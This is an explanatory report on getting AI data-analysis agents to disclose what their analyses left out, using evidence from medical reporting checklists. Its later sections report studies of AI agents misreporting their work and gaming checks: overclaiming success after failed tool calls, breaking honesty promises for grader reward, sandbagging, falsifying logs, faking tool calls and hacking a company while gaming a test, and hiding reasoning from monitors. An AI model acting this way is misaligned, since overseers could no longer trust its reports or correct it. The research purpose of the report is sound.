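Advisers with a conflict of interest suggested $3.32 more than their own private estimate when the conflict was undisclosed, and over $7 more when it was disclosed to the estimator. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate to make up for the distrust they expect, or may feel less guilty because the estimator has been warned. Estimators generally did not discount the advice enough. The same team examined both explanations in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011).

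These experiments did not involve AI, and an agent summarising sales earns nothing from a high figure. An agent might still show a loosely similar effect by putting all its caveats in the form and then wording its summary more boldly, but this would need testing. The company that sells the agent is more like the advisers. Once the form has warned the user about unread files, the company may see less reason to make the agent read them. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, raise the same concern about medicine, where relying on disclosure could replace efforts to reduce conflicts of interest.

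Even a precise warning may not undo the effect of a number that someone has already seen. In another experiment in Cain's dissertation, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population. Each question came with a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some students also read one of four warnings: that whoever supplied the suggestion wanted them to answer too high, that the person wanted them to answer too low, that the suggestions were random, or that someone might have been trying to influence them. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

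The experiment had only about 14 students for each of the eight combinations of suggestion and warning, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. If the result holds more widely, an agent should leave out a three-year growth rate that it cannot support, because a reader may use the number despite a warning.

In some later experiments, disclosure reduced bias when advisers had a reputation to gain or lose, when clients could punish them, or when they worked under strong professional norms. Cain and Banker doubt that these findings apply to doctors. In several of the experiments, advisers knew the correct answer or a narrow range for it, so bad advice was plainly a lie. In one, a client who chose to impose penalties was certain to penalise the advisers who had lied. A doctor with a conflict of interest can usually defend the advice as an honest opinion. Cain ran the original experiments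 and is not a neutral judge of later ones, although the designs do differ.

Claims about scope are closer to those later experiments than to a doctor's opinion. The execution record can show whether the claim "I read all three files" is true. Comparing such claims with the record and rejecting false reports would create some of the conditions under which disclosure worked. This would not help with questions of judgement, or with honest mistakes that the record does not reveal.

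### Caveats in AI answers

*The Transparency Trap* (2026) examined disclaimers warning that AI-generated information could be wrong or incomplete. Participants still regarded the content as generally credible. The disclaimers had about as much influence (an average score of 3.24) as similar ones on financial information (3.27) and medical information (3.23). Some participants took the warning as a sign of honesty, and one said it increased their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limitations. People who were used to AI products also seemed to no longer notice a warning that always appeared at the top of the page.

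A general disclaimer is the same on every answer, so readers learn nothing from it about a particular one. Readers may take "Files opened: 1 of 3" more seriously because it is specific, but they might still stop looking after fifty forms that showed nothing unusual. The software could reduce this risk by keeping the full form in the background and showing a field beside the answer only when something is missing.

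*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large controlled experiment in which explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, including incorrect ones. People relied less on incorrect answers when the AI cited sources or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

A scope statement with nine neatly completed fields may reassure readers, as an explanation does, even if the calculation is wrong. But if its record counts do not add up, readers could notice the inconsistency.

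### When the reader ignores a true disclosure

If the owner reads "Files opened: 1 of 3" and still believes that sales rose over three years, the disclosure has not prevented the mistake. The share of mistakes that a form prevents depends on the reader as well as on the agent:

share prevented = share of forms that are accurate × share of those that readers notice and understand

Suppose, for illustration, that agents that skipped files disclosed this correctly in 80% of cases, and that a third of owners noticed and understood the disclosure. The form would then prevent about 27% of the misunderstandings. Making every form accurate would raise this to 33%, while getting two-thirds of owners to notice and understand the disclosure would raise it to 53%. Nobody has measured either share for a scope statement, but the trial of limitations sections suggests that the share of owners who notice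 and understand could be low.

A disclosure that the first reader ignores can still help someone else. The owner's accountant, or a program that receives the report, could reject the three-year claim by comparing the period asked about with the dates present in the data. This works only if the owner forwards the report with the form attached and the recipient makes the comparison.

For serious gaps, the system could avoid relying on the reader's attention. If files remain unopened, it could ask the owner whether to read them before it answers. It could also withhold a statement about three years when the data cover only one. Both measures act on the conclusion, where the trials of spin found larger effects, although none of the trials tested a system that interrupts its user. If the system asked about every small gap, the owner would soon learn to click "continue" without reading, so it would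 need a threshold, such as any unopened file or any year missing from the period requested.

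## Observational studies of adherence and of checklists completed without the content

In the randomised trials, merely asking authors for a checklist changed their papers very little. Observational studies cover far more papers, and their results look more favourable. They compare journals that endorse a guideline with journals that don't, or papers from before and after a new rule. But they cannot easily isolate the checklist's effect, and some authors complete the checklist without putting the information in the paper.

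### Better reporting in journals that endorse CONSORT

The largest comparison is a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. Turner and colleagues summarised it in 2012. The review pooled 50 evaluations of 16,604 trials and looked at 27 measures of complete reporting, most of them single checklist items. Trials in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27, and the difference was statistically significant for five at the review's strict 1% level. For example, trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to explain how staff were kept from knowing the next patient's treatment in advance (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61).

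The items closest to scope showed weaker results. Across sixteen evaluations, the improvement in reporting the flow of participants through the trial was not significant. Endorsing journals did slightly worse at describing who was eligible (a ratio of 0.95), but the interval of 0.56 to 1.62 is compatible with a sizeable effect in either direction. The "sample size" item did improve significantly, but it covers how researchers decided how many people to recruit, not how many they analysed.

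None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, so stricter editors or more careful authors could explain the better reporting. Eleven avoided part of this problem by comparing the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT, but reporting may have been improving everywhere during that time.

The evidence from animal research is less favourable. *ARRIVE has not ARRIVEd* examined papers on animal welfare, pain relief and anaesthesia five years after the ARRIVE guideline appeared. Reporting had improved slightly both in journals that supported the guideline and in those that did not, and the two groups did not differ significantly in fully reported items. A general improvement in reporting would produce this pattern even if journal endorsement had no effect.

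### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013 the Nature journals began requiring life sciences authors to complete a checklist when revising their papers. *Did a change in Nature journals’ editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compares almost 450 articles from these journals, published before and after the change, with a similar number on related topics from other publishers. The assessors worked from copies without dates or journal names. The table gives the results for experiments on live animals. The four core items are randomisation, blinding, sample size calculation and exclusions.

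| Reported in the article | Nature journals, before | Nature journals, after | Other journals, before | Other journals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusions from the analysis | 13.9% | 30.7% | 9.8% | 11.6% |
| Exact sample sizes | 45.8% | 69.3% | 46.3% | 47.1% |
| All four core items | 0% | 16.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

Subtracting the change in the other journals accounts for the general trend. Reporting of exclusions rose by 16.8 percentage points in the Nature journals and by 1.8 points in the others, a difference of 15 points. For exact sample sizes, the difference was almost 23 points. These are large gains on two items that a scope statement would also contain.

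The subtraction cannot remove the effects of anything else the Nature journals did at the same time. The researchers think that editors and reviewers probably began to pay more attention to reporting, and they mention that the journals worked with authors to get the checklist completed. In the ARRIVE trial, *PLOS ONE* asked for a checklist, but nobody compared it with the manuscript. Enforcement could therefore explain much of the difference between the two results, but the journals also differed in their authors and checklists.

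Even with this effort, most papers on animal experiments did not report exclusions. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research*, another study of the Nature checklist, looked at articles from 2013 and 2015. About half of them omitted exact sample sizes for some of their data. The study also points out that authors receive the checklist after their experiments are over, although they could find it online earlier.

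Much of the improvement came from researchers stating that they had not used blinding, which the assessors accepted because the checklist concerned reporting. The share of papers that reported using blinding rose from 4% to 22.8%. Among the remaining papers, the share that at least addressed the subject rose from 1.6% to 55.3%. These statements did not make the experiments more reliable, but they let readers see the weakness, which is also the purpose of a scope statement.

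### Templates for students

A template is more like a form with fixed fields than like a checklist that authors complete after writing. *Enhancing reporting through structure* tested one with physiotherapy master's students in Barcelona who were planning trials for their theses. The template used items from SPIRIT, the guideline for trial protocols, as subheadings with short explanations. The 17 protocols from the year with the template adequately reported an average of 8.24 of ten core items, compared with 6.35 for the 17 from the year before. After adjustment for language and submission date, the difference was 1.79 items. The paper gives three slightly different confidence intervals for this figure, all well above zero.

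Both groups attended a three-hour class on the SPIRIT items, so the class alone is unlikely to explain the gain. But the researchers did not assign the template at random, so the second year's students may have been stronger. Most of the students were new to writing protocols, and experienced researchers might benefit less.

Students did not always write the right content under a heading. About half of the protocols described their outcomes adequately in each year, with or without the template. The others fell short mainly because students did not separate the main outcome from the rest or say how they would measure it. A single box labelled "period" could fail in the same way if an agent entered the dates the user had asked about instead of the dates it analysed.

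### What authors still leave out

Recent reviews show that authors often omit the details that most directly describe the scope of an analysis. Kaliterna, Žuljević and colleagues (2025), in *Completeness of Reporting and Intervention Description in Articles on Psychological Interventions*, examined research on young people with scoliosis and found that only three of eight randomised trials gave the number of participants in each analysis. Yousif, Jamel and colleagues (2025), in *Facelift Randomized Controlled Trials Compliance With CONSORT Checklist*, found that five of ten trials reported the flow of participants with losses and exclusions, and six gave the dates of recruitment and follow-up. Some of these trials are decades old, so the figures do not reflect only current practice.

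Missing data are a more common gap in reporting. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global research trends, reporting and handling of missing data in observational studies*, reviewed 88 studies of people with diabetes and mild cognitive impairment, all published since 2020. Twenty studies reported how much data was missing, three acknowledged missing data without giving an amount, and 65 did not mention missing data. Some of the 65 may have had complete data, but readers cannot tell. In the studies that gave an amount, the average was 9.1% and the highest was 38.1%.

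Liu and colleagues found 14 studies that had excluded people because of missing data, and 13 of them gave the number excluded. This is encouraging for a scope statement, although the 14 would not include a study that excluded people without disclosing it.

A good overall score can conceal these gaps. Cho and Kim (2026), in *An evaluation of STROBE reporting compliance in cross-sectional studies*, reviewed 192 papers from a Korean nursing journal and found average STROBE compliance of 74.0%, but few of the papers explained how they handled missing data or included a flow diagram. In *Evaluating Long-Term Effectiveness and Safety of Glaucoma Surgical Innovations*, all 27 studies described their statistical methods, but 16 gave no explanation of how they handled missing data. Anyone who measures an agent's adherence should therefore report each field separately, because in an average, a complete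 title and method could offset an empty exclusions field.

Data cleaning may be the least reported item. In *Using routinely collected primary care records to identify and investigate severe asthma*, Stewart, Kee and Hart (2021) checked 12 studies against RECORD. They write that none described its data cleaning methods, although their table lists one that did.

These reviews cover narrow fields and do not compare authors who completed a checklist with authors who didn't. They show which details are missing but not whether a checklist would have led authors to include them. Human reporting rates may also be a poor guide to what AI agents can report, since a researcher may have to search months of notes for data-cleaning steps that an agent has just written as code.

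### Twelve checklists compared with their papers

A completed checklist should at least agree with the paper it accompanies. Blanco, Biggane and colleagues (2018) tested this on 12 randomly selected trials published in *Trials*, *BMJ Open* or *PLOS ONE* in 2016 or the first half of 2017. All three journals require authors to submit a CONSORT checklist, which they publish with the article.

Six of the 12 trials needed one of CONSORT's extensions, which had been available for years, but none of the six used it. For the other six trials, Blanco and colleagues compared the authors' checklist entries with the published text on six core items, including participant flow and losses and exclusions. They graded each item as completely, partially or not consistent. Only one paper was completely consistent on all six items.

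The worst problems concerned randomisation. In one trial, the authors claimed to have explained how they concealed the order of treatments. They wrote that they made a card for each possible sequence and picked one "blindly" for each participant. A reader could not tell from this whether anyone had been able to see or change the order before a participant was assigned, which is the information the item asks for.

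A sample of six papers is too small for a reliable rate. Only one was consistent, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 64%. The grading was also strict, since an item counted as only partially consistent if the information was in a different part of the paper from the one listed in the checklist. Authors fill in page numbers when they submit, and peer review and typesetting can move the text afterwards. Still, the study shows that contradictory checklists can be published despite editing and peer review.

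*Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* (Kousholt, Præstegaard and colleagues, 2023) found similar contradictions in animal research. It examined 250 papers from 2018 with at least one author at a Danish university. Eighteen claimed to follow ARRIVE, but none came close to fulfilling it. Three of the 18 included a checklist, and these checklists also did not match the papers. Some entries listed information such as the animals' health status as "not relevant", although it was important to the study.

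An AI agent could use "does not apply" in the same way, but if the code contains a join, software could reject that answer in the field for joined tables.

### Carelessness, misunderstanding and deliberate box-ticking

A checklist completed without the content meets the definition of gaming whatever the author intended, but the remedy depends on the cause. A careless author may need a reminder or a check, and one who misunderstood an item needs clearer wording. Neither remedy would help much with an author who knows the information is missing and ticks the box anyway.

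Blanco and colleagues suggest that some authors pay too little attention to CONSORT and that others struggle to interpret it. The wording may be partly at fault. The item on blinding begins with "if done", so authors who did not blind anyone may conclude that they have nothing to report. Blanco and colleagues recommend deleting those words. Other authors used "randomly" in its everyday sense, writing for example that a nurse "randomly opened" an envelope, and may have believed that this described their randomization method.

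Kousholt and colleagues attribute the poor entries on animal welfare to authors having very little time or knowledge. Neither team interviewed the authors, so these explanations are interpretations of the finished documents, which don't show whether a false tick came from haste, confusion or dishonesty.

The direction of the errors is some evidence of intent. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* examined disagreements between accounts of the same trial about its main outcome. The discrepancy favoured the trial's results in eight cases and did not in another eight. This suggests negligence or error more than an attempt to improve the results, since deliberate changes should mostly favour them. But 64% of the discrepancies lacked the information needed to rate them, and the study concerned outcomes, not checklists.

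The same test would work on scope statements. An agent that copies numbers carelessly should understate its scope about as often as it overstates it. If nearly all its errors made the analysis look more complete than it was, carelessness would be a poor explanation. That would still not prove intent to deceive, because an agent that fills in the form from its plan would also tend to overstate what it did.

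In the small *BMJ Open* trial of an expert check, authors mostly supplied missing details when asked, which also fits carelessness or misunderstanding better than concealment. An author with something to hide might have withdrawn the paper or replied vaguely.

### Formulaic papers from an American health survey

Authors can also choose data to suit a result and then describe their choice accurately. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES, whose data anyone can download, to link a single factor to a single health condition, such as vitamin D to depression. They found 341 published since 2014. The number averaged four a year until 2021, then rose to 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

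To look for selective use of data, they took the 14 papers about one marker of inflammation and compared the years analysed with the years available. They counted ten that used only some of the available years. Two of the papers examined the marker's link to diabetes. One used data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although NHANES had the necessary data from 1999 to 2020.

The count of ten includes both small and large gaps. One paper, on overactive bladder, used data only up to 2018, although data were available up to 2020. Suchak and colleagues did not repeat the comparison for all 341 papers. The typical paper covered only four years, but a short period is not suspicious in itself, since NHANES does not measure everything in every survey.

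An unexplained choice of years matters because the analyst may have tried many periods and published only the most striking result. NHANES runs in two-year cycles, and the ten cycles from 1999 to 2018 contain 55 unbroken periods. Someone who tried them all could easily present a chance pattern as a discovery, although the periods overlap and so do not give 55 independent chances of finding one. Suchak and colleagues stress that they cannot tell which authors, if any, chose their hypothesis after seeing the results.

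Suchak and colleagues inferred the role of AI in the surge from the speed of the increase, the similarity of the papers and the software packages that load NHANES data directly into analysis code. They did not measure AI use in any of the papers. General growth in research on health data does not explain the surge, because papers mentioning "biobank" increased much less steeply. But the packages would also speed up a person working without AI, and Suchak and colleagues suggest a rejection letter to reviewers in which they blame the packages for making such studies "very easy to do".

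The editorial *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* suggests that groups could build a grid of variables and correlate them all in search of significant results, a process that needs no language model. Paper mills, covert businesses that sell low-quality or fabricated manuscripts, may produce some of these papers, but Suchak and colleagues do not attribute any particular paper to one. In their commentary on the study, *More science friction for less science fiction*, Byrne and Stender (2025) write that similar manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed procedures at some journals.

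### Whether STROBE would have caught the missing years

Most of these papers would probably have passed a STROBE checklist. *Obesity and cholesterol*, a study of data from Qatar, includes its completed checklist. Item 5 requires "relevant dates, including periods of recruitment, exposure, follow-up, and data collection", and the paper's entry is a page number. The diabetes paper that used data from 2017 to 2020 could truthfully have done the same, because the item does not require authors to report which other years were available.

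RECORD comes closer to covering the choice of years. For a public survey, researchers would answer its item on database access with "fully", and a strict editor might then ask why they left out most of the years. As worded in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, its item on filtering covers data availability as well as quality. A demanding reader could apply this to the choice of years, but the item does not explicitly require a reason for leaving out usable data.

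The field for available but unused data would show the gap, with an entry such as "1999 to 2016: available, not used". The author could still invent a reason afterwards, for example that only recent data were relevant, and readers of a medical paper usually cannot test such a reason. An AI agent's execution record would show whether the agent had run the code on other periods before choosing one.

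Even a perfect scope statement would not reveal a problem spread across many papers. Suchak and colleagues found 28 papers that each linked a different factor or measurement to depression, except that two covered physical activity. When they treated these as 28 tests of the same data and applied a standard correction for multiple testing, only 13 links remained significant. Each paper could have disclosed its own data accurately, and its readers would still not have known about the other 27. The same would happen if a company asked an agent for 28 separate analyses and circulated only the interesting ones.

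### False entries as checkable claims

Supporters of checklists can reply that a false entry is better than none, because it commits the author to a claim that others can test. Blanco and colleagues could do their study only because three journals publish authors' completed checklists.

This defence works only if the entry is precise enough to test, such as a file count rather than a page number, and if somebody checks it and acts on the result. Researchers often register a trial's plan publicly in advance, so anyone can compare it with the published paper. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* identified 89 articles that reported discrepancies between the two. Only one of these articles came from a team that tried to have the discrepancies corrected, by sending 58 letters to journal editors. A later trial gave peer reviewers information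 about the registration, but this did not reduce discrepancies.

A false checklist entry can mislead readers until somebody checks it. Blanco and colleagues suspect that a completed checklist gives editors and reviewers false confidence in the manuscript. A later correction would help the next reader, but it would come too late for a shop owner who had already ordered stock based on the report.

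## Getting AI systems to disclose by training, prompting or checklist

Journals can only ask authors to disclose more, but developers can train AI agents to do so. Developers improve most agents through reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The grader is often another AI model. If it gives higher scores to reports that look complete, training can teach the agent to hide what it left out.

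### Why admitting a gap can cost reward

Suppose that during training the shop's agent opens only one of the three files. It can claim to have used all three, which earns 1 point if the grader believes it and nothing if the grader notices. Or it can admit the gap and earn r points. If the grader notices false claims with probability p, the claim earns 1 − p points on average, so honesty pays only when

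r > 1 − p

If a grader caught one false claim in five and gave half a point for an honest partial answer, a false claim would earn 0.8 points on average, compared with 0.5 for the honest answer. The developer could raise the reward for honest partial answers, but if they earned nearly a full point, the agent would have little reason to open the other files.

AI judges can mistake confident wording for evidence of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports this in simulated customer-service tasks, where agents wrote confidently whether or not their actions had worked. Agents falsely claimed success in 44% to 52% of failures where only the agent controlled the system, but in 3% of failures where a simulated user could also check it. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the checking may not explain the whole gap.

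Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on what they believe about their grader. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.

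The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training had made the model's behavior depend much more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. The experiment did not test disclosure of scope, and the rates do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The 9% rate does suggest that a model can become much more honest if it expects honesty to be rewarded.

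Reward pressure may explain false reports, but Smyth and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that training tasks were so easy that models always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. Their study did not test either explanation.

### A second report rewarded only for honesty

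OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model's honesty separately from its work. The model first answers the user, and a grader scores the answer. A system message then asks for a confession, in which the model lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and names any uncertainties or difficult judgements. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty. Admitting a fault cannot lower the reward for the answer, even if the model got that reward by cheating.

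OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction without confessing in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, this is a share of all answers, not just of those that broke an instruction. If the model had broken instructions in a fifth of its answers, it would have failed to confess in about 22% of those.

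The model could also deceive the grader that scores its confession. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task honestly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, cheating gets more reward on average. Denying it in the confession might also fool the grader half the time, but a model that admits to cheating can point to the code that did it, which is easy to verify. Honesty in the confession therefore gets more reward on average as long as the grader accepts a true confession more than half the time.

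One experiment supports this argument. OpenAI asked a model for texts with a set number of words in each sentence and scored them with a weak grader that was bad at counting. In a letter from a chef, the model wrote "(12)" after a first sentence of 11 words. Such labels fooled the grader more and more often as training went on. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures. The false labels resemble an invented sample size in a scope statement, so it is encouraging that the model corrected them when doing so carried no penalty.

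### What confessions miss

OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake. Similarly, rewarding an agent for honesty cannot make it report that a join dropped a year of data if it has not detected the loss.

In a January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to identify the instruction it had broken. Before training, it had often reported being unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), in which the model had read that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, it admitted to giving wrong answers but did not disclose that it gave them to stay below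 the limit. A data-analysis agent could similarly disclose that it dropped 700 orders without disclosing that those orders weakened its conclusion.

Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may answer honestly only the questions that people think to ask. If a user asks "How have sales developed?", a confession about following instructions might omit the files the agent never opened, because the request didn't mention them. A scope statement could supply the missing questions, and confession training could encourage the agent to answer them truthfully. Nobody seems to have tested the two together.

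Some models also confess too readily. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B admitted to traits it had not been trained to have, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A false admission about unread files would waste the shop owner's time but would be easy to disprove from the execution record.

The timing of the operator's question also matters. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models had to predict their own conduct from a description of a situation. Their direct answers had almost no relation to what they later did (a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be perfect), and on average they understated harmful behaviour. Asking an agent in advance whether it discloses unread files would therefore reveal little. A confession comes after the task, when the agent still has its actions in context.

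*Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a small set of extra weights to report honestly, which the developer switches off while the model writes its main answer. Training these weights therefore cannot affect the main answers. Confessions use the same weights for answering and reporting, so training for honesty could in theory make the main answers worse.

### Training models to admit failure

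OpenAI has also tried to make the main answer more honest. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed o3's false claims about its own actions on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on tasks they could not complete and rewarded them for admitting it. The GPT-5.6 models, released after this change, still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench.

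Smyth and colleagues had no version of GPT-5.6 without the training for comparison, so the training may have helped. But it may have taught models only to report obstacles, such as a file that will not open, and not to notice work they left undone.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a more favourable result. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final replies to past ChatGPT conversations and used software to label the replies. Sol misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5 did in the same test. These were mostly ordinary conversations, though, and OpenAI also describes a worse case from its own staff's use of the model. Sol changed a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew that it had not. Its script contained the expected answer, and Sol could have made the same false claim on a checklist.

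OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is weak evidence about honest reporting, because OpenAI had described GPT-5.6's overclaiming as mostly low in severity.

Developers can also check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs of hidden gaps. In an early comparison by Barak and colleagues, this reasoning often gave a monitoring system better evidence than the model's confession did. But OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating information in its chain of thought. If that trend continues, developers may need to rely more on separate reports.

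### No request, a general request and a required field

Most companies that use an agent cannot retrain it, but they can change its instructions. Two experiments compared a general request to be careful with a required field, though neither involved data analysis. No published experiment seems to have made this comparison for disclosing the scope of a data analysis.

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because an attachment was missing. One set of instructions asked only for an accurate and helpful answer. Another also told the model to disclose limitations and not to claim anything it had not observed. The last required four fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action. People labelled all 3,600 answers.

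In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values that only a tool could supply, such as an account balance, and made the tool return an unusable result. The standard instructions told the model to base its answer on the tool's result. One variant added an instruction to check that result. Another required the model to begin with a line giving the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED". Sethi and colleagues counted an answer as dishonest if it gave a value that the result could not support, or if it invented a rule or limitation as its reason for not answering.

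| Instructions | False claims of success (Zhu and colleagues) | Dishonest answers (Sethi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about failure | 22.8% | 14.1% |
| General request to disclose or check | 9.3% | 6.5% |
| Required field or fields | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The general request worked much better for some models than for others. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, it cut false claims from 34% to 3% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for Nemotron Super 3. With the four-field form, no model's rate exceeded 2%. A company that uses several models would therefore have more reason to choose the form.

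The fields may not explain all of the improvement, because Zhu and colleagues changed the wording and the rules at the same time as the format. Sethi and colleagues attribute the success of their status line to giving the model an approved alternative to answering, which supports allowing "not checked" in a scope statement. They also defined what counts as a failure, including empty results and unreadable text, and a scope form could define its entries in the same way.

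Every tool call in both experiments failed, so an agent that always wrote "FAILED" would have looked perfectly honest. The results therefore do not show how often a required field leads an agent to reject good data. The average rates also depend on how much pressure users applied. In the first three models that Zhu and colleagues tested, the rate of false claims was close to zero for neutral requests but reached 85% when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers.

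Gaps in scope are also harder to notice than most of these failures. In the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, Gemini gave no dishonest answers under the standard instructions when the tool reported an error, but 45.3% of its answers were dishonest when the tool reported success and had blacked out the value. A join that drops a year of data also reports success, and it doesn't even leave a visible mark such as "[REDACTED]" in the result. A required field would probably help less in that case, unless the agent first counted the records for each year.

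Giving AI agents more time to reason is not a reliable substitute for telling them to disclose information. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (Li, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that making customer-service agents reason privately before each step did not reliably lead them to tell users more. In one case, a customer wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. An agent without the extra reasoning warned that it could only cancel the whole order, and the customer decided to keep the order. An agent with the extra reasoning left out the warning, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. Telling agents to disclose such constraints improved their overall performance.

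### Checklists for papers written by AI

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required checklists for research written mainly by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes two. The first, adapted from NeurIPS, covered methods and ethics. The second recorded how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, including data analysis, rather than which data the analysis used.

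The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete, though they do not say how many of these lacked a checklist. They report no audit of the checklist entries in the other 253, so we cannot tell from the conference whether AI-led teams completed their checklists truthfully. The checklists are public, so someone could still compare them with the papers.

The organisers used software to search the web for every cited work. It found no match for at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers (56%). The search may have missed some works that exist, but the requirement to complete two checklists did not keep doubtful references out of the papers.

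AI reviewers scored the papers before any human saw them, and one review shows that a grader can reward incomplete analysis. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a paper "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", but the human reviewer noticed that the analysis did not fully cover all three datasets and suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or shown only the good results.

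For *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025) submitted papers written by their own AI system to the conference. The system starts from a published method, keeps changing it until the new version beats the original, and then writes a paper. A form that covers only the final run would leave out the failed attempts, so the form for a system like this should also include the number of versions tried. Miyai and colleagues list risks including invented descriptions that are hard to detect and papers written to get a high review score.

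AI can also check forms that people have completed. In 2024, researchers submitting to NeurIPS volunteered 234 papers to try an assistant that used a language model to compare their checklist answers with their papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* reports that over 70% of the authors surveyed found it useful, although some complained that it was inaccurate or too strict. The study also found that authors could improve the assistant's verdicts by inventing justifications. An AI checker given only a scope statement and the report could have the same weakness, which is a reason to give it the execution record as well.

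### Whether the medical findings carry over

A checklist completed by an AI agent may be less reliable than one completed by a human author, even though the agent does not tire of filling in forms. A researcher who does not remember how many patients dropped out has to look up the number, leave the space blank or knowingly make it up, whereas a language model can write a plausible number without looking it up and without any sign that it did not.

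Blank fields can be more informative than full ones. When Sethi and colleagues required a status line, at least 99.7% of the answers marked "FAILED" were honest. Among the answers that left the line out, 46% to 49% contained an invented or unusable value. But if a developer rewarded agents for returning complete forms, the agents would probably learn to fill in the line every time, and a missing line would no longer be available as a warning.

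Agents may also behave differently when they expect a check. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that in 48% of samples, GPT-5 reasoned about how the test would score it. In a test of whether GPT-5 would falsify a log, the rate of deception rose from 3.4% to 21% when the prompt stated the model's goal more forcefully, with wording like "nothing else matters". An operator who asks for a truthful scope statement could undermine that request by also insisting on a finished report no matter what.

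Some agents have even tampered with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. Medical trials of checklists did not have to consider authors who could rewrite a study's records while it was running.

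In one respect, agents should be easier to correct than doctors. Doctors usually cannot bring back patients lost to follow-up during a trial, but the shop's agent can still read the other two files and repeat the analysis when the owner asks.

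## Building and checking the disclosure from the execution record

An agent cannot disclose a loss of data that it has not noticed, however well its developer has trained or prompted it. Software can avoid this problem by counting the records before and after each step and entering the numbers in the scope statement. The agent then writes only the entries that need judgement.

### What software can count

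Suppose the shop owner asks whether regular customers spend more per order than new ones. The agent loads the 2025 file, drops the orders with unreadable dates and joins the rest to a customer list. It then drops orders with no delivery cost and fits a statistical model. The table shows what happens to the orders at each step, using invented numbers.

| Step | What software can count | What needs judgement |
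|---|---|---|
| Load | 1 of 3 order files opened; 12,000 of 36,000 orders loaded | Whether one year is enough to answer the question |
| Filter | 700 removed for unreadable dates; 11,300 left | Whether those orders have something in common, such as the same till |
| Join | 400 without a match in the customer list; 10,900 left | Whether orders from unlisted customers belong in the analysis |
| Drop missing | 550 without a delivery cost; 10,350 left | Whether those orders differ from the rest |
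| Model | 10,350 orders used | Whether the model suits the question |

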